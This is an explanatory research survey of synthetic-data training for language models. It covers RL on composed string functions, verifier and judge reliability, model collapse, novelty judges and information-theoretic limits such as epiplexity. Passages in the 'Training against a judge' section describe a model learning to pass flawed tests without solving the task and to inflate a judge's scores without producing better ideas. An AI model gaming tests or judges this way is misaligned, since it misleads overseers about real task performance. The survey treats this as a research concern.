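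### Reinforcement learning on composed problems

A program can also join two problems and check the model's final answer, leaving the model to work out how to combine the skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the skills were 25 operations on strings, such as removing vowels or repeating every character. Each operation had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what the operation did.

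The researchers first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of each function and asked it to work out the results. They kept its correct answers, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and answers, so that it learned what each function name meant. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

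Accuracy on problems with three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although no training problem had more than two. A model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions alone reached about 90% accuracy on those, but stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on anything longer.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the trained and original models over many attempts. On one- and two-function problems, the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found with their models, but on harder problems it widened. With five functions, the gap was 4 points at one attempt and about 25 points at 1,024. This looks like extension, because the original model didn't catch up even with many attempts. It also suggests that new abilities may not show up on a benchmark made mostly of problems the original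 model can already solve.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on a different task, Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model that had practised the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but only about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions. A model without the basic Countdown skills solved none. Learning to combine skills in one task can therefore help in another, provided the model already has the skills required for the other task.

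Fine-tuning on correct answers worked much less well. Over several rounds, Yuan and colleagues had the model attempt the same two-function problems and fine-tuned it on its correct solutions. It reached only 15% on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three. This matters for the proposed loop, which also trains on selected outputs. But fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times as high as reinforcement learning did, so the method wasn't the only difference.

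*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found a similar contrast in a small model trained to rewrite strings of symbols step by step, a task where every step could be checked. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped at first but then levelled off, and the model's solutions contained many invalid shortcuts. With reinforcement learning, the model gradually learned to combine several steps into larger valid ones and reuse them. The same approach helped Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid compressed solutions that the original rarely found in 1,024. This is good evidence that training extended the model's capabilities, though as in the string experiments, the reward depended on exact answers.

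Not every model learns to combine skills this way. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that included no combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation. It found that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills too.

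*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. It used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without them, the model gained nothing, even though it could solve the individual parts and trained only on combined problems. The results may differ because Llama had already seen nested functions in ordinary code and could solve some two-function problems from the start, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward.

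Joining problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems with known answers so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On problems made from three originals, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the originals alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 78.4% and 58.5%. Since the models trained on the originals alone already solved many of these problems, the gains could be sharpening.

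### Joined labels as a starting point

When a model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Cai and colleagues solved this problem with a teacher's solutions. Shin and colleagues instead used joined labels on a version of the string task, with a small Transformer that had practised chains of one or two functions.

On chains of five functions, direct reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer, even after generating 80 million tokens. Each token was one character and each attempt was limited to 480 characters, so the model failed more than 160,000 times. In the other condition, the original model answered each step separately, a program joined the steps for 512 problems, and the model trained briefly on the results, only 77% of which were correct. It then solved 11.5% of the test problems, and 19.2% after reinforcement learning that generated half as many tokens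 as the direct run.

This is the clearest case of extension in the study, because the original model had failed so many times on the same kind of problem. Part of what the trained model learned may have been to continue past two steps. The original model solved 77.3% of the test problems when a program fed it one function at a time, so the trained model was still far from making full use of its ability to apply single functions.

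The warm-up helped less where direct reinforcement learning could already make progress. On programs that combined three Python functions, Qwen3.5-2B reached 55.6% accuracy after the warm-up, almost the same as the 54.3% it reached through direct reinforcement learning with twice the computation.

### Combining robot actions

*Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, Lu and Peng, 2026) used a looser way of joining skills in a robot-control experiment. It worked with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Such a model may learn to put a cube on a tray and a mug on a plate, yet fail to put the mug on the tray.

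To create demonstrations of the new pairing, the researchers changed the model's internal activity while it controlled a simulated robot. They averaged the activity for each known task to get two lists of numbers, T₁ and T₂. At each moment, they added (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂) to the model's activity, with α rising from 0 to 1. This pushed the model towards the first task at the start and the second task at the end, so that it might pick up the mug as in one task and move to the tray as in the other. A simulator checked whether the robot succeeded within a set number of steps. The researchers kept 30 to 40 successes for each new task and used them for training.

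A model called π0.5 improved from 35.5% to 88.2% success on one set of new pairings and from 46.6% to 95.6% on another. The added demonstrations covered the same pairings as the tests, so the experiment shows that a model can learn combinations from automatically generated demonstrations. It doesn't test whether the model can then handle pairings it has never practised.

A trained model generated the demonstrations, guided by existing demonstrations of the original tasks, and the simulator checked them. People chose the pairings. Peng and colleagues do not specify which model generated the data for π0.5. If it was the related model π0, π0.5 learned from another model's outputs rather than its own.

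The results for π0 itself are more informative. Its success rates on the two sets were 2.0% and 16.0% with the original training. Steering the model during the test raised them to 81.0% and 85.0%, and training on the new demonstrations gave 85.9% and 90.5%. Most of the ability was therefore available through steering alone, and training made the steering unnecessary. Training also slightly reduced performance on the original tasks, from 96.8% to 95.6% on one set and from 98.8% to 96.1% on the other. For π0.5, the reported scores on all four sets of original tasks are identical before and after training, which seems unlikely if the researchers measured them again. All the experiments were in simulation and combined only two skills at a time.

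## Selecting which outputs to keep

In the robot experiment, a simulator checked every demonstration. Creative prompting often produces outputs that no simulator or answer key can check, such as a proposed link between two fields, so a person or a model has to judge them. Selection can then improve the training data only as far as that person or model can tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

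Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, but filling one in may take an hour. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference a computational gap. They distinguish it from a factual gap, such as recognising a name without being able to recall it, and an aesthetic gap, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. A program can check whether a Sudoku is right, but aesthetic judgments have no agreed measure. Gwern's example of the pun involves an aesthetic gap, as does much of the work of judging new ideas.

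Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that filtering brings before any training:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

Here f is the model that generates, g is the model that judges, and J is the average quality of the outputs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 24 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are correct. The gap is the 17-point increase from 40%. The relative gap is that increase divided by the 60 points of possible improvement, or 29%.

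Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models gained nothing from selecting answers with nearly every judging method. Among larger models, the relative gain from selection grew with the compute used in pretraining, at least for the more stable judging methods. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

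The gap also depends on the task. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve three smaller ones. A short program can check a Sudoku solution, but applying the same rules may still be too hard for a small language model. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model.

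The trivia result seems to conflict with the findings of Davidson and colleagues, who trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. But they judged wrong answers supplied by the researchers, while Song and colleagues' models judged their own. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder to reject. When Davidson and colleagues later changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model that filters its own outputs could therefore approve a claim that its training has since replaced.

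### How much information a choice supplies

Choosing one of n outputs supplies at most log₂(n) bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 1,024 supplies at most 10 bits, so it can make an output at most 1,024 times as likely as before. If a model produces an idea once in a million attempts, even a perfect judge choosing from batches of 1,024 will find it in only about one batch in a thousand.

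*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that choosing the best of n samples changes the model's output by at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats on average. For 1,024 samples, this is 8.6 bits, less than the 10 bits needed to identify the chosen sample. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is accurate when there are far more possible outputs than samples, and too high when there are fewer. If a model has only 16 equally likely answers, selection can't supply more than 4 bits, however many samples are drawn. Creative prompting could help by giving the judge a more varied set of candidates.

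By the same arithmetic, a teacher that writes examples can contribute much more information than one that only picks them. Suppose the tokens of a teacher's solution have a surprisal of one bit each, on average, under the student model. A 300-token solution then supplies 300 bits, compared with 10 for picking the best of 1,024 attempts by the student.

These are upper limits, and the bits describe whatever the judge selects for, which may not be quality. If the model judges its own outputs, the bits contain no new information about the world, by the data processing inequality, so any gain is of the computational kind that Huang and colleagues describe.

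### Rare good ideas and imperfect critics

Gwern expects almost all random combinations to be useless, which would make selection much harder. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a critic passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, the critic keeps 90 of the 100 good ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the ideas it keeps are good.

The critic still helps, since it raised the share of good ideas about eighteenfold. If one in ten of the original ideas had been good, two-thirds of the ideas the same critic kept would have been good. A critic that works well on ordinary questions can therefore fail on rare discoveries, even when it is just as accurate on both.

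A second critic with the same pass rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The two together keep 81 good ideas and about 250 bad ones, so 24% of the kept ideas are good. But critics may share a weakness, such as a liking for confident technical language. Suppose 1% of the bad ideas fool every critic, and the critics' other errors are independent. The share of good ideas among those that pass every check is then:

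| Number of checks | All errors independent | 1% of bad ideas fool every critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 6.2% |

When the checks share errors, the fourth makes the set worse, because it rejects another tenth of the good ideas while the 999 bad ones that pass every check remain.

Real checks fall between these two columns. Song and colleagues asked models to judge mathematics answers in three ways and found that the verdicts were only weakly correlated. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave 3.7. This improvement is useful but much smaller than fully independent errors would allow.

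In this example, half of the kept ideas would be good only if the critic passed fewer than one bad idea in 1,000. Exact checks can be this strict. A proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and Shin and colleagues' carry filter removed every sum for which their rule would fail.

### What a verifier passes on to the model

A training set can contain many errors and still teach something. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors are tolerable in a simplified problem where a model sorts points into two classes. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. They define

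p\* = φ / (φ + ψ),

and prove that, given enough data, the retrained model becomes as accurate as any model could be if the generator's error rate is below p\*. This amounts to requiring that the kept correct labels outnumber the kept wrong ones. Random selection has a p\* of one half, and a verifier that never keeps a wrong label has a p\* of 1. For the critic in the example above, p\* is about 95%, which would be excellent for most tasks but is too low when 99.9% of ideas are bad. The theorem is about class labels, so it applies to ideas only by analogy.

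Feng and colleagues also had Llama 2 write news summaries, then trained on those a verifier selected. Selecting by similarity to the real summaries worked better than training on all the real summaries. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities improved the result somewhat, but selecting by a fine-tuned Llama 3's probabilities did not, even though Llama 3 was the better summariser. This differs from Song and colleagues' finding that stronger models make better judges, perhaps because Song's models gave explicit verdicts on each answer. In another experiment, on a matrix calculation, the generator could not identify its own good outputs at all, and only an outside verifier helped.

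Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked where repeated selection eventually leads. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The true coefficients are θ\*. The model estimates them from a small set of real data, uses its estimate to generate synthetic examples with some random noise, and passes these to a verifier. The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts an example if

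|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The verifier accepts an example only if y is close to the verifier's own prediction. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The model then re-estimates the coefficients using only the accepted examples, and the process repeats.

For example, a coefficient might have a true value of 10, while the model's first estimate is 12 and the verifier's is 10.5. The synthetic examples scatter around 12, but those nearer to 10.5 are more likely to pass, so the model's next estimate might be 11.2. This reduces the error from 2 to 1.2. After many rounds, the estimate settles at 10.5. A model that started at 10.2 would also end up at 10.5, which would increase its error from 0.2 to 0.5.

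The early gain comes from trading variance for bias. An estimate based on little data varies a lot, because a different sample would have given a different answer. The filter pulls all such estimates towards the same place, which reduces this variation, but it introduces a systematic error if the place is wrong. If the verifier is unbiased, the expected squared error of one coefficient changes in one round from 1/μ² to roughly

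a²/μ² + a/n,

in units of the noise variance. Here μ² grows with the amount of real data, n is the number of accepted examples, and a is a number below 1 that depends on the filter. With μ² = 100, a = 0.8 and n = 800, the error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0074. A biased verifier adds a term that no amount of synthetic data removes.

Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from a noise term that disappears as the number of accepted examples grows. If the factor is 0.64, about 1% of the original squared distance remains after ten rounds. The verifier's strictness changes only how fast the estimate converges to θ_c. Since θ_c is the value the verifier treats as correct, it matches the true value only if the verifier has no bias.

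They tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. In each round, a second network, the verifier, estimated how likely each synthetic image was to be real, and the generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality collapsed. But the best verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator was recovering information the verifier had already learned, which counts as outside help by the definitions used here. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

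The proof assumes that the synthetic inputs point in fixed, perpendicular directions, so each coefficient can be treated separately. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, instead drew the inputs at random and used a verifier that measures errors exactly. Even with this verifier, a stricter filter left fewer examples and did not always give a better model. When training adjusted only some of the coefficients, the error fell and then rose as the filter tightened.

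Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generated answers can help. With very little randomness, the filter mostly accepts examples that the model already gets right, so training on them changes little, but too much makes the accepted examples scarce and noisy. This is a theoretical reason to want unusual outputs, though random noise in a regression is very different from a creative combination of ideas.

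In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training a model on its own outputs makes errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. They also prove that the model can prevent this without an outside verifier, by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. The model may still need an outside verifier to improve, because preventing decline is a weaker achievement than improving. Filtering by confidence also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, since otherwise the filter would keep the mistakes.

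### Model judges of originality

Tests and proof checkers always return the same result for the same input, and persuasive writing doesn't affect that result. But a test suite can miss a bug, and a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Originality depends on what other people have already written and what they would find obvious, so researchers often use a language model to judge it.

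These judges can be very unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, choosing ones whose originality the reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas given only the name of a research area, and assumed these were less novel than the praised papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human, and chose the human idea every time.

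The researchers then asked six models which idea in each pair was more novel, changing one detail of the set-up at a time. One version of the prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing this information changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 points. When a verdict changed, at least one of the two answers must have been wrong, whether or not the assumption about the generated ideas holds. The same change could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

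Some judges did reasonably well at deciding whether a single idea was novel. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a mixture of praised papers and generated ideas, with the two classes weighted equally. But more elaborate methods did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored about 78 with unlimited web searches, at ten times the cost. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest simple prompt.

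Showing the judge related papers sometimes made its judgments worse. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing two papers that each contained half of it, the judge dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This matters for recombination because every output of a recombination loop fits that description. Making the prompt more lenient doesn't solve the problem, because removing its warning against trivial contributions made every judge worse at comparing praised papers with generated ideas.

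LLM judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions from published papers with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 generated from the same background reading. On 50 pairs, one expert found the published question less obvious in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%, with many ties. The experts said that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow. If both judges score that form highly, adding the second one to the loop would remove few of the bad questions. The study is small, and the experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

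Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had written about the puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers, and received 25,139 sets of ratings. They also had three models rate the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, and the models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Every existing automated method performed close to chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses.

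Training on expert ratings helped. A 14-billion-parameter model that Bao and colleagues trained this way picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. They compare this with 61% agreement between reviewers of conference papers, though reviewing a whole paper is a different task. Using such a model to select outputs could improve the loop, but it would also bring in the judgment of thousands of scientists from outside.

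All these results may look worse than they are because human experts often disagree, and no judge can match experts who disagree with each other. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's novelty scores with expert ratings of 98 research ideas and reports agreement comparable to an earlier system's. In that earlier system, the correlation was 0.42 between model and human and 0.41 between two humans. In some settings, a model may therefore be about as good as one more human reviewer, but that is still a weak filter when good ideas are rare.

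### Whether the chosen ideas work

Even expert approval of an idea doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in practice. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. Scores for the model's ideas dropped significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure.

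*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that before the ideas were carried out, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 and of the experts' ideas at 4.83. Afterwards the ratings were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The novelty rating of the model's ideas fell by 1.05, while the experts' rating hardly changed. A loop that kept the ideas with the highest initial scores would have favoured the model's ideas, even though their advantage disappeared after the work was done.

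Predicting results directly is no easier for an ordinary model. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, even with access to related papers. Newer models may do better. A system built for the task was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results to train models to make such predictions. Those results come from experiments that people have already run, so using them would also count as outside help.

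### Training against a judge

A weak judge loses most of the benefit of a large sample. Suppose 1,000 ideas vary in quality along a bell curve, and a judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.35, the ceiling Bao and colleagues found. On average, the idea with the highest score will be 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the rest of its high score will come from the judge's errors. A perfect judge would find an idea 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. It would need only four or five candidates to match the weak judge's choice from 1,000.

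Training can weaken the judge further. The selected ideas have more of whatever the judge overrates, such as technical vocabulary, and the model learns to produce it. In the next round, most ideas have this feature, so the judge's scores are less useful for finding the good ones. A program that checks whether a sum is correct avoids this problem, but a flawed set of tests doesn't, because a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

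Song and colleagues saw a related effect without training. They had models compare answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the improvement generally shrank with each round. They suggest that answers that survive to later rounds are more likely to have benefited from the judge's errors. When they did train on the selected answers, the gap between generating and judging almost vanished within two or three rounds.

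The judge can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) in which a model trains repeatedly on the outputs with the best rewards. The average reward reaches its maximum, but the model ends up producing only outputs with that maximum reward. In a loop meant to find unusual ideas, this would remove the variety that the creative prompts introduced.

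For judges of novelty, the damage from training is still a prediction. A direct test would train a model for several rounds on ideas that one judge selects, and ask experts who had no part in the selection to rate a random sample from each round. If the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' ratings stayed flat, the model would have learned only to raise its scores, without producing better ideas.

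## How training on computed text can teach something new

A judge can only choose among outputs the model has already produced. Those outputs come from the model's weights, its prompt and chance, so it is not obvious that even the best of them could teach the model anything. Information theory makes this doubt precise.

### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that seeing B reveals about A. Let X be whatever the model should learn about, D the data about it, and Z the weights after training. If training uses nothing related to X except D, then

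I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. Suppose a newspaper reports that it rained on three days last week but doesn't name them. Rewriting or analysing the report can't reveal whether it rained on Tuesday. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because a coin flip is unrelated to Tuesday's weather.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. If the model Z_t writes the training data and the next model Z_{t+1} learns from nothing else, then

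I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Combining outputs doesn't change the result, because every part of the combination came from Z_t.

A similar limit applies to single texts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and running a short program on the text can raise this complexity by little more than the program's own length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses limits of both kinds to argue that a model doesn't improve just by learning to reproduce its own outputs, and that it needs a criterion for improvement other than matching them. The paper concedes that these limits set an upper bound but don't determine which methods work within it.

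The inequality assumes that nothing else related to X enters the loop, which rules out answer keys and human judges. It also counts everything that someone could work out from the data with unlimited computation, which is far more than real models can work out.

### Storing the results of computation

The number 2,021 has the prime factors 43 and 47. Anyone who knows the number already has all the information needed to find them, so by Shannon's measure the factors add zero bits. Being told the factors still saves the work of computing them, which for a 600-digit number could be beyond any existing computer.

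Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes the same point with chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, but nobody can examine every possible continuation. Stockfish, a chess program, finds strong moves by searching many continuations. A developer could run it on a million positions, record its choices, and train a language model to predict each choice from the position alone. The model would play fairly well without searching. The recorded moves contain nothing that the rules did not already imply, so Gwern concludes that the training transfers computation rather than information.

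Stockfish would still count as outside help, because the model did not do the searching. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, comes closer to a self-contained loop. Its network guides a search that finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on those moves, and the improved network guides a better search. The only outside input is the rules of chess, which also determine who won each game.

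Gwern's equivalent for a language model is to train on the best of many sampled answers, as Huang and colleagues did. Their training produced sharpening, but the chess example shows that repeated computation can also produce extension. AlphaZero can always get a more accurate answer by searching further, whereas a language model that samples more answers to an open question may only repeat the same mistake.

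### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes limited computation into account. They describe a dataset X in two parts: a program P that predicts the data, and the extra bits needed to specify the data given those predictions. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the one with the shortest total description:

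P\* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E is an average over possible datasets. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner.

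A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a trivial one. A million alternating 0s and 1s also have almost none, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. If the best description of a third dataset uses a 50,000-bit program and leaves 600,000 bits unpredicted, its epiplexity is 50,000 bits.

Computation can also create apparent randomness with no structure to learn. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that looks random to anyone without enough computing power to search for the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner with a realistic time limit, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. A loop that only makes its text harder to predict could therefore be producing noise.

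Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. For each token, they take the model's loss when the token first appears in training (the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions) and subtract the final model's loss on the same token. The sum of these differences is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages half a bit above its final level over 10 million tokens, the estimate is 5 million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

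This estimate is a heuristic. A more rigorous method adds up the differences between a student model's predictions and a teacher's during training, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate tends to be several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked the tested datasets similarly.

### Computations that create structure

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation can increase epiplexity. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the result of rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity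 was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation did not determine how much there was to learn.

In another experiment, models trained on chess games written as a list of moves and a final position. Some saw the moves first, which makes the final position easy to work out. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. Given enough computation, the second order produced higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the final position first were better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues suggest that useful synthetic data should come from computations that are hard to reverse.

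A model can even learn a procedure that the program generating its data never used. One such program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability of each symbol following another. When the researchers hid part of the table from the model, it learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence. The program only sampled from the table, without estimating anything.

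Higher epiplexity doesn't always mean better learning. When models had enough computation to simulate rule 54 step by step, epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because a short simulation replaced many complicated shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any given task, because it measures structure whether or not that structure is relevant.

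In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tried to use the measure to steer a training loop. They used two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy, the writer, generated text, and the other, the learner, trained on it. The writer was rewarded when a new batch helped the learner predict all the text written so far. After fine-tuning on seven language tests, the learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

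The reward added only 0.7 points over plain self-training, in which a learner trained on text from an unrewarded copy of GPT-2 scored 76.0. Su and colleagues consider the differences between their methods small compared with the variation between runs. About 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain came from a single test of grammatical judgment, on which the original model's scores varied widely over three runs. Every learner also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

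Two alternative rewards made the loop go wrong. Rewarding text that GPT-2 could easily predict produced heavy repetition, while rewarding improvement on the current batch alone pushed the writer's output towards noise. The epiplexity reward produced no gain when both models started with random weights, so the loop apparently relied on what GPT-2 had learned from human writing.

### Letting an outside signal in

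Li and colleagues escape the inequality by dropping its first assumption. Let S be an outside signal that influences what the model learns, such as the verdict of a proof checker. The limit then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what D contains. By their criterion, synthetic data can improve a model only if this term is greater than zero.

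They identify one pattern of failure, in which a model keeps training on its own outputs without an outside signal. In their own work, for example, a judge model had to infer from a conversation what a user wanted and decide whether a reply provided it. When they retrained the judge repeatedly on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed.

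One successful approach uses exact checks, such as tests for programs and proof checkers for mathematics. Another uses softer standards, such as a teacher model or a written set of principles. Li and colleagues argue that softer standards can work if they stay fixed while the student changes. A judge that keeps training alongside the student may drift with it and stop providing an independent signal.

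The criterion explains why verifiers are so useful, but a model can improve without meeting it. Huang and colleagues trained models on the models' own most probable answers, and the models became more accurate without any outside signal. The inequality limits how much information a model's weights can contain about the source, but a model can get better at using that information even if the amount stays the same or falls.

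The same problem arises in chess. If D includes the rules, they already determine the best moves, so Stockfish's choices add no information about those moves in Shannon's sense. The last term is zero, yet training on those choices helps. The same argument applies to a proof checker if the model's data include the rules of logic. To cover these cases, the criterion would have to measure information relative to a learner with limited computation, as epiplexity does. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative and leave the effect of verifier errors over repeated training to future work.

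### Which combinations are worth learning

Together, these results suggest that a combined example is likely to be useful if producing it involves work the model doesn't do when it answers directly, and if there is some reason to trust the result.

Suppose a model can differentiate functions but often fails to integrate them. It multiplies x² by sin x and differentiates the product to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. Integrating that result is a new problem with a known answer, x² sin x plus a constant. The model now has a correct solution to a problem it might not have been able to solve, and a program can check the differentiation. Training on many such problems could teach the model to integrate more functions.

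*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems in which one model poses problems, solves them and checks the solutions. All three roles draw on the same weights, so they create no new Shannon information. But posing and checking are often easier than solving, and the solver can learn from the difference. If the difference is too large, the problems are effectively noise to the solver and it learns nothing.

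Each of Shin and colleagues' joined labels similarly stores the computation done by several calls to the model and by the rule.

Many combinations contain no new computation. For example, "Copper conducts electricity and whales are mammals" joins two facts that the model can already state separately. This may be why conditional fusion helped less than the other kinds of fusion in the experiments by Pei and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier self-play system whose problem-writer tended to produce trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

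Training on loose analogies is riskier. A model asked to connect fungal networks with city traffic might claim, without calculating or checking anything, that both always send material along the shortest route. Training on that claim would make the model more likely to repeat it. High epiplexity would not reveal the mistake, because false data can have plenty of structure. For example, if a program added numbers as though they were in base 9 and presented the results as ordinary sums, a model trained on them could learn the pattern and give many wrong answers.

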